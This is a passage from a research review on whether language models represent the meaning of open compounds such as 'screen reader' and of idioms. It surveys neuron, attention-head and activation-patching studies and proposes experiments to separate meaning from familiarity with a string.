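The previous-token heads found in many models can supply x. In Pythia, the MLP of layer 0 runs in parallel with that layer's heads and receives only the current token, so such a neuron can first appear in layer 1. The researchers show example neurons for all 21 compounds from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

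The neurons look much less specialized on ordinary text. One in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model responds to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven" and many other unrelated sequences. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a piece of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples would not guess that the neuron also responds to "prime factors".

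The model can still tell the compounds apart by combining several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but otherwise respond mostly to different things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. Researchers call this superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition suits word pairs especially well because only one pair can end at any token, so two pairs never have to share neurons at the same position.

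These results are the best evidence in this report that a model forms a signal specific to an open compound, and not just a link between its words. They don't show that the signal carries the compound's meaning. The neuron in the idealized example would work equally well for an ordinary phrase such as "avid reader". Gurnee and colleagues chose only compounds with a distinct meaning, so their study doesn't show whether models also form such signals for frequent word pairs that lack one.

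Model size also suggests that detecting a compound is much easier than knowing what it refers to. In the neuron study, detecting the compounds took a similar number of neurons in small and large models, the smallest of which had 70 million parameters. Salas found that only models with about 2.8 billion parameters or more could define "screen reader". The comparison is loose because the compounds in the neuron study are far more common than "screen reader".

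The model also may not depend on the neurons that a probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues could also read facts about people, such as their occupation, from individual neurons. When they removed these neurons one at a time, the model's ability to classify the people hardly changed. Other neurons may have held the same information, or the model may have computed the fact earlier, with these neurons only responding to the result. The same could be true of a "social security" neuron.

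### Heads that copy whole words

If the last token holds a representation of the whole term, other parts of the model should be able to read it from there. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes attention heads, called concept induction heads, that seem to do this. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it receives as "window" + "p" + "ane", these heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word. Ordinary induction heads, which copy repeated text one token at a time, attend to "window", the next token to write.

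To find these heads, the researchers wrote prompts with a string of random tokens followed by a name, then repeated the random tokens. They took the output of one head at the last random token, just before the point where the name would repeat, and copied it into a run whose first half contained different tokens. Then they measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token. A head that copies one token at a time should not raise that probability, because the first token comes next. When random tokens replaced the names, the largest effects on the second token were at most a third as large in all four models. The heads thus seem to copy familiar units, not arbitrary stretches of text.

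The attention patterns agree with this, though only moderately. In Llama-2-7B, the heads' scores for copying names had a correlation of 0.44 with their value-weighted attention to the last token of a name. The correlation between their scores for token-by-token copying and their attention to the next token was 0.63, and some heads do both kinds of copying.

Removing the two kinds of head has different effects. The researchers gave models a list of ten words and had them produce a second list, which could be a copy, a translation, or synonyms or antonyms:

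| Task in Llama-2-7B | Concept induction heads removed | Token induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Gets worse | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either removal because each route is enough on its own. When the researchers removed 32 token induction heads and had the model copy a whole sentence, it paraphrased. After the same treatment, Llama 3 8B shortened a Python loop without changing what it did. Removing the token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia 6.9B.

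The researchers then tested what information the concept heads carry. They ran one prompt to translate a Spanish word into Italian and another to translate a Japanese word into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of the top concept heads from the first run into the second, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese instead of the Japanese one. This worked best with 80 heads, about 8 percent of the total. Copying the outputs of a different set of heads, which signal the task, changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

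A Chinese word shares no spelling with a Spanish one, so these outputs must carry more than a list of pieces. The researchers selected the heads for copying names and then tested them on translation, which makes the result more convincing. Copying these outputs changed what the model wrote, which partly resolves the doubt about whether it uses what researchers can decode. But translating "child" only requires the vector to identify the same concept in both languages, not to represent what children are like.

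For open compounds, translation is a useful test only if the correct translation isn't word for word. "Screen reader" is "lector de pantalla" in Spanish, literally "reader of screen", so a model could get it right by translating each word separately. "Living room" would be a better choice, because one French word for it is "salon". If the vector at " room" made a model write "salon" in a prompt that contained nothing else from the original text, the vector would have to hold information about the pair that neither word supplies alone.

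## Tests of whether the linked term carries its meaning

The vector at the token " reader" can identify the term "screen reader" without encoding any information about software, speech or blind users. A test for meaning needs a standard for what counts as meaning, and examples that separate a term's meaning from how often its words occur together.

### What would count

A successful probe shows only that a state carries the information being probed for. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) distinguishes carrying information from representation in a stricter sense, which also requires that later operations respond to what the state is about. It gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though the tree doesn't use them to keep track of it.

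Harding (2023), in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, proposed three conditions for language models, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. Applied to "screen reader", they come to roughly this:

- **Information:** The vector at " reader" carries information about what the term denotes, for example that it is software that turns the contents of a screen into speech.
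- **Use:** The model uses this information in a task, such as answering whether a screen reader works with the monitor switched off.
- **Misrepresentation:** The state can be wrong, and the answers then go wrong in a matching way. If you copy in the state from "mind reader", the model should start to describe someone who knows other people's thoughts.

The monitor question is a good test because word association points to the wrong answer. A general drop in performance would not meet the last condition, since almost any damage to a model causes one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three conditions to a small network that compares inputs. One of the network's internal states tracks whether two faces show the same expression, and the network needs that state to answer correctly. When the state indicates "same" for two faces with different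 expressions, this helps explain the network's wrong label.

The main objection to Harding's conditions is that they tie each representation to one task. Salas's models could define accessibility terms but couldn't reliably find violations in code, so the same state might represent "screen reader" for the first task and not for the second. *Representation in large language models* argues that tying representations to tasks makes explanations less general. It also drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves.

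Success in a single task would not show that a model represents what "screen reader" means. Testing the same state in several tasks would address this. The misrepresentation condition is still a useful experimental test, even if it isn't part of the definition of representation, because an error that matches a particular content is hard to explain unless the state had that content.

### The unstated relation in a compound

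Noun compounds are useful because the words don't state how they are related. A screen reader reads screens aloud, but a mind reader doesn't read minds aloud. Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024), in *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?*, give the examples of a brick house, which is made of brick, and a country house, which is in the country. They tested whether models represent such relations, using 300 compounds in 60 groups of five. One group was:

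| Compound | Relation | Shared with "mountain breeze" |
|---|---|---|
| mountain breeze | located in | |
| kitchen breeze | located in | second word and relation |
| storm breeze | during | second word only |
| mountain cabin | located in | first word and relation |
| mountain magazine | about | first word only |

They put each compound in a short sentence, such as "It is a mountain breeze", and compared the vectors within each group:

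```
distance in the model:     1 − cos(h₁, h₂)
distance in meaning:       0 if the two compounds have the same relation, otherwise 1

score for a group:         correlation between the two distances over its pairs
```

This method is called representational similarity analysis. Ormerod and colleagues left out the pair "storm breeze" and "mountain magazine", whose relations the original dataset doesn't compare. Of the other nine pairs, three have the same relation and six don't. Two-thirds of each group share a word, so a model that detected only shared words would score zero.

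The models were BERT or similar models, including 25 copies of BERT with different seeds. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but more training, had the best score, about 0.2. This score is modest, but the vectors hold a lot of information besides the relation.

Besides shared words, the meaning of the first word alone could help a model, since "kitchen" and "mountain" are both places and "storm" is not. The researchers therefore also ran the two words in separate sentences and averaged their vectors. RoBERTa scored significantly higher with the words together in nine of its 12 layers, and a smaller version of it did so in five of six. XLNet, another model tested, showed no significant difference, so its score probably came from associations with the single words. A Japanese BERT, included as a control, showed no difference either.

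The comparison shows that associations of the single words can't fully explain RoBERTa's result. RoBERTa may still have stored "mountain breeze" as a familiar pair, together with the contexts in which it occurs. Ruling that out would require testing compounds the model has never encountered.

### Left-to-right models

Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, repeated the tests on four models with a causal mask. They also added a word after the compound ("and", "but" or "that") and measured the score there. These are the highest scores in any layer:

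| Model | First noun | Second noun | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Phi-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

At the first noun, the model hasn't yet processed the second, so the scores of 0.08 and 0.09 must come from the first noun alone. They roughly show how much a single word's associations can contribute.

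The scores are highest after the compound ends. The model may still be computing the relation at that point, or the result could come from the measurement, because the vectors at "breeze" and "cabin" also differ because the words themselves do, while the next word is the same in every sentence. In either case, a study that looks only at " reader" could underestimate what the model has computed about "screen reader".

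All four models scored higher with the two words together than apart. The difference was significant in almost every layer of Llama, in the middle layers of GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model, and in some later layers of Phi-1.

A finer test used 60 of the compounds, for which 34 people had rated 18 possible relations. For each pair of compounds, Kendrick and colleagues trained a linear regression on the other 58 to predict the ratings from a vector. They then checked whether the predictions for the two held-out compounds were closer to their own ratings than to each other's. Guessing would succeed half the time.

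GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model did clearly better with the words together. Phi-1 and Llama did nearly as well with the words apart, which Kendrick and colleagues take to mean that these two had learned in training which relations go with which words. Alternatively, the regression may have combined the words, since it received information about both. It could learn that a fuel followed by an appliance usually means "uses", even if the model had never related the two. The test therefore can't show that Phi-1 and Llama don't combine the words themselves.

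### Compounds that nobody has used before

People have little trouble interpreting new compounds. *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which participants largely agreed on what a "stew skillet" or a "swamp squash" would be. The first noun tends to describe how a manufactured thing is made or used, or an essential property of a natural kind. A model could interpret a compound missing from its training data if it had learned such regularities, but not if it had only stored familiar pairs.

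*From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (2023) found that GPT-3 did well on known compounds but struggled with new ones, apparently because it relied on memorized definitions. *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?* (2024) also found serious limitations when models had to transfer an interpretation to a similar but new compound. Current models may well do better. Both studies tested the models' answers, not their internal states, so even a success would not show which components produced it.

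Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024) reached a similar conclusion about multiword expressions in general, including compounds and idioms, in their survey *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*. They found that models captured the meaning of these expressions inconsistently and relied on surface patterns and memorized information. The models did better with expressions that were less idiosyncratic and less ambiguous. Miletić and Schulte im Walde also point out that the studies they reviewed are hard to compare.

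They found that information about the meaning of such expressions sits mainly in early layers. *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics* (2025) found the same when it predicted how far the meanings of 868 German compounds follow from their parts. Its results were weaker than earlier ones for English. In the left-to-right models of Kendrick and colleagues, however, the relation between the nouns is clearest in middle and later layers. The two findings are compatible if a model first detects that a pair is unusual and only later computes or retrieves its meaning, but no study here tests that order for compounds.

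### Idiom heads in Gemma 2

An idiom's meaning is further from the meanings of its words. "A piece of cake", for example, can mean something easy. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, traced how Gemma 2 2B gets from the words to the idiomatic meaning in eight English idioms.

Gomes compared the vector at the last token of "That was a piece of cake" with the one at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6. For versions with a near-synonym, such as "That was a slice of cake", it stayed below roughly 0.45. To find the attention heads behind the difference, Gomes ran the idiom and replaced individual connections between tokens with those from the near-synonym version:

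```
effect of a connection = cos(h_easy, h_before) − cos(h_easy, h_after)
```

Here h_before and h_after are the idiom's vector before and after the replacement. A large positive effect means the connection helped bring the vector closer to "easy".

Nearly all the important connections ended at the idiom's last token. In the "piece of cake" example, these connections were in layers 0 to 2, and the vector moved towards "easy" in layers 3 and 4. Head 0 of layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms, with effects from 0.09 to 0.20. Gomes calls it and a few other heads "Idiom Heads".

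The two exceptions were "a piece of cake" and "rocket science". "Rocket science" is the only open compound in the set, and its largest effect for any head was 0.03. One example can't show that compounds work differently, but it is a reason not to assume that these heads would also link "screen" to "reader".

Despite its name, the "Idiom Head" seems to have a different match for each idiom and no general signal for idioms, much as head 7 of GPT-2 favours particular pairs of tokens. Gomes compared the head's queries and keys across four idioms with the same grammar. The query at "bucket" and the key at "kicked" had a dot product of 72. The average was 28 with "booted" or "punched" in place of "kicked", and the dot product was 10 for "bucket" with "missed", which comes from another idiom. The separation isn't perfect, since "hit" reached 50.

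The near-synonyms are a good control for grammar and literal meaning, but not for familiarity, because only "piece of cake" is a set phrase. Familiarity alone would hardly move a vector towards "easy", so the measure does capture something about meaning. But words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so the vector might have moved just as far towards "That was hard". Testing this would be simple and would make the result much stronger.

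Gomes also found that early processing changes where later heads attend. In one case, a layer 2 head at "cake" attended to "piece" partly because earlier layers had already treated the words as belonging together. The heavy line between them in an attention plot would then be partly a result of the model having already recognized the term. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) raises the same possibility for heads that link verbs to their subjects, and compares the effect of intervening on those heads with that of the same intervention on other heads.

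### Moving an idiom's meaning into another sentence

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether idioms change what a model writes next. The researchers put 245 idioms that also make sense literally into sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". "Old" or "sick" would fit the figurative meaning, and "angry" the literal one. For each idiom, they collected 20 continuations that a larger model preferred after a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and 20 that it preferred after a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They scored each reading by the total probability of its 20 continuations.

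In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the attention output of layer 1 at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the sentences lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Removing early MLP outputs had a similar effect, while removing attention or MLP outputs at these tokens after layer 4 changed little. After layer 0, the interventions affected the paraphrases much less, so idioms depend more on the early layers than ordinary phrases do. Three other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

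The researchers then selected the 20 heads whose removal most consistently hurt the figurative reading and helped the literal one. They copied the outputs of these heads and of the early MLPs from the idiom into the literal paraphrase:

| Components copied into the literal paraphrase | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads and early MLPs | +0.17 | −0.29 |
| Random components | −0.01 | −0.01 |

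This comes close to the matching error that Harding's third condition requires. The text says that someone would kick a container, but the model continues more as if he would die. The effect varied greatly between idioms, though, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the figurative score.

The control is also weak because most of its random heads are in later layers than the selected heads. Of the 20 selected heads, 18 are in layers 0 to 3, compared with only four of the 20 random heads. Since changes after layer 4 had little effect, random heads from the same layers as the selected ones would have been a fairer comparison. Copying the MLP outputs also brings back information about the word "bucket", which the paraphrase doesn't contain. Copying from "fill the bucket" instead would show how much of the shift comes from the word and how much from the idiom.

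Even so, this experiment separates meaning from co-occurrence better than the others here. The continuations were chosen because they fit "die", not because they often follow "kick the bucket", so recognizing the string alone would not obviously make a model rate them as more likely. Some may still often follow the idiom, a problem that testing rarer combinations would reduce.

When the sentence "The vending machine ate his coins" came first, removing the layer 1 MLP output still lowered the figurative score by 0.33, so the model had evidently begun to retrieve the figurative meaning even though the context made it unlikely. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the reading towards the literal meaning. Both readings remain available at the end. The word after the idiom, "because", mainly carries the figurative reading, while a more direct route from the idiom's tokens to the prediction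 mainly carries the literal one.

"Screen reader" allows a similar test. In "As a slow screen reader, Ana prints out long articles", the term refers to a person rather than software. A model that had only one fixed meaning for the term would treat Ana as software, or fail to use the context until later layers corrected the error.

### Choosing between the senses of "lamb"

The "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" sentences in *Start Making Sense(s)* test a simpler ability, choosing between senses a word already has. People had rated how related the noun's two uses were in each of 504 sentence pairs, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (same sense). In the best Pythia model, the distance between the noun's two vectors explained 60 percent of the variation in these ratings, close to the 64 percent that Rivière and Trott report for human raters.

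In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated" depend heavily on the form of the sentence. When a verb or another noun determined the sense, as in "He swung the bat", largely different heads attended to that word. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model attended to the word that determined the sense whatever its part of speech, so they are better candidates for a general role in distinguishing senses. Across nine seeds of the smallest model, the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise.

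To test whether this attention matters, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key matrices to zero, so the heads could no longer select tokens by content. In the small model, this lowered the score more than doing the same to other heads in the layer, and the extra drop was about a fifth of the original score. In the larger model, the extra drop was under 1 percent on average, and the best layer had no extra drop.

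Comparing the distances with human judgments tests meaning more directly than attention weights could, but a simpler process might produce some of the same agreement. If the head only adds part of the vector for "marinated" to the one for "lamb", two uses of "lamb" will be far apart whenever their modifiers are. Modifiers that suggest food have similar vectors, so the distances would track the senses of "lamb" even if the model never selected one. Checking how well the modifiers' own vectors predict the ratings would show how much of the agreement remains to be explained.

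Rivière and Trott name another missing control, a noun with only one sense. "Pork" has no second sense to rule out, so if the same heads attend just as strongly to "marinated" in "marinated pork", they probably combine any noun with its modifier. They would still be useful for choosing a sense, and perhaps for "screen reader", but they wouldn't be specialized for meaning.

### A step towards meaning or recognition of a string

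One interpretation of these results is that attention brings information about "screen" to " reader", and the early MLPs respond to the pair by adding what the model has stored about screen readers. Linking the tokens would then be a step towards the term's meaning. The idiom experiments support this best, because the vectors move towards a paraphrase with different words and the model's continuations change to fit that meaning.

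On the other reading, the early layers only recognize a familiar string, and the model then produces the kind of text that usually surrounds it. The separate matches for each idiom and the earlier failures on new compounds fit this reading. So do the confident but wrong expansions of ARIA, where models had evidently learned what sort of text to produce but not what the letters stand for.

These readings overlap, since a model has to recognize the pair before it can retrieve what it has stored about the term. The disagreement is about what recognition leads to, and the evidence is hard to interpret because familiar terms are also the ones whose meanings a model has had the most chance to learn. An experiment would have to vary the two separately:

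| | Meaning follows from the words | Meaning has to be learned |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "avid reader" | "screen reader" |
| New | "stew skillet" | an invented term that the text defines |

For the last case, a text could define a "glass reader" as a program that describes photographs aloud and use the term again a few sentences later. Researchers could copy the vector at that later " reader" into a prompt without the definition and ask what a glass reader does. If the model answered correctly, and a vector from a text with a different definition made it answer according to that definition instead, the vector would carry a meaning that the model could not have known from seeing the term before. Repeating the test with "screen reader" and "avid reader" would show whether the vector for a familiar compound carries this kind of content or only a signal that the two words often occur together.
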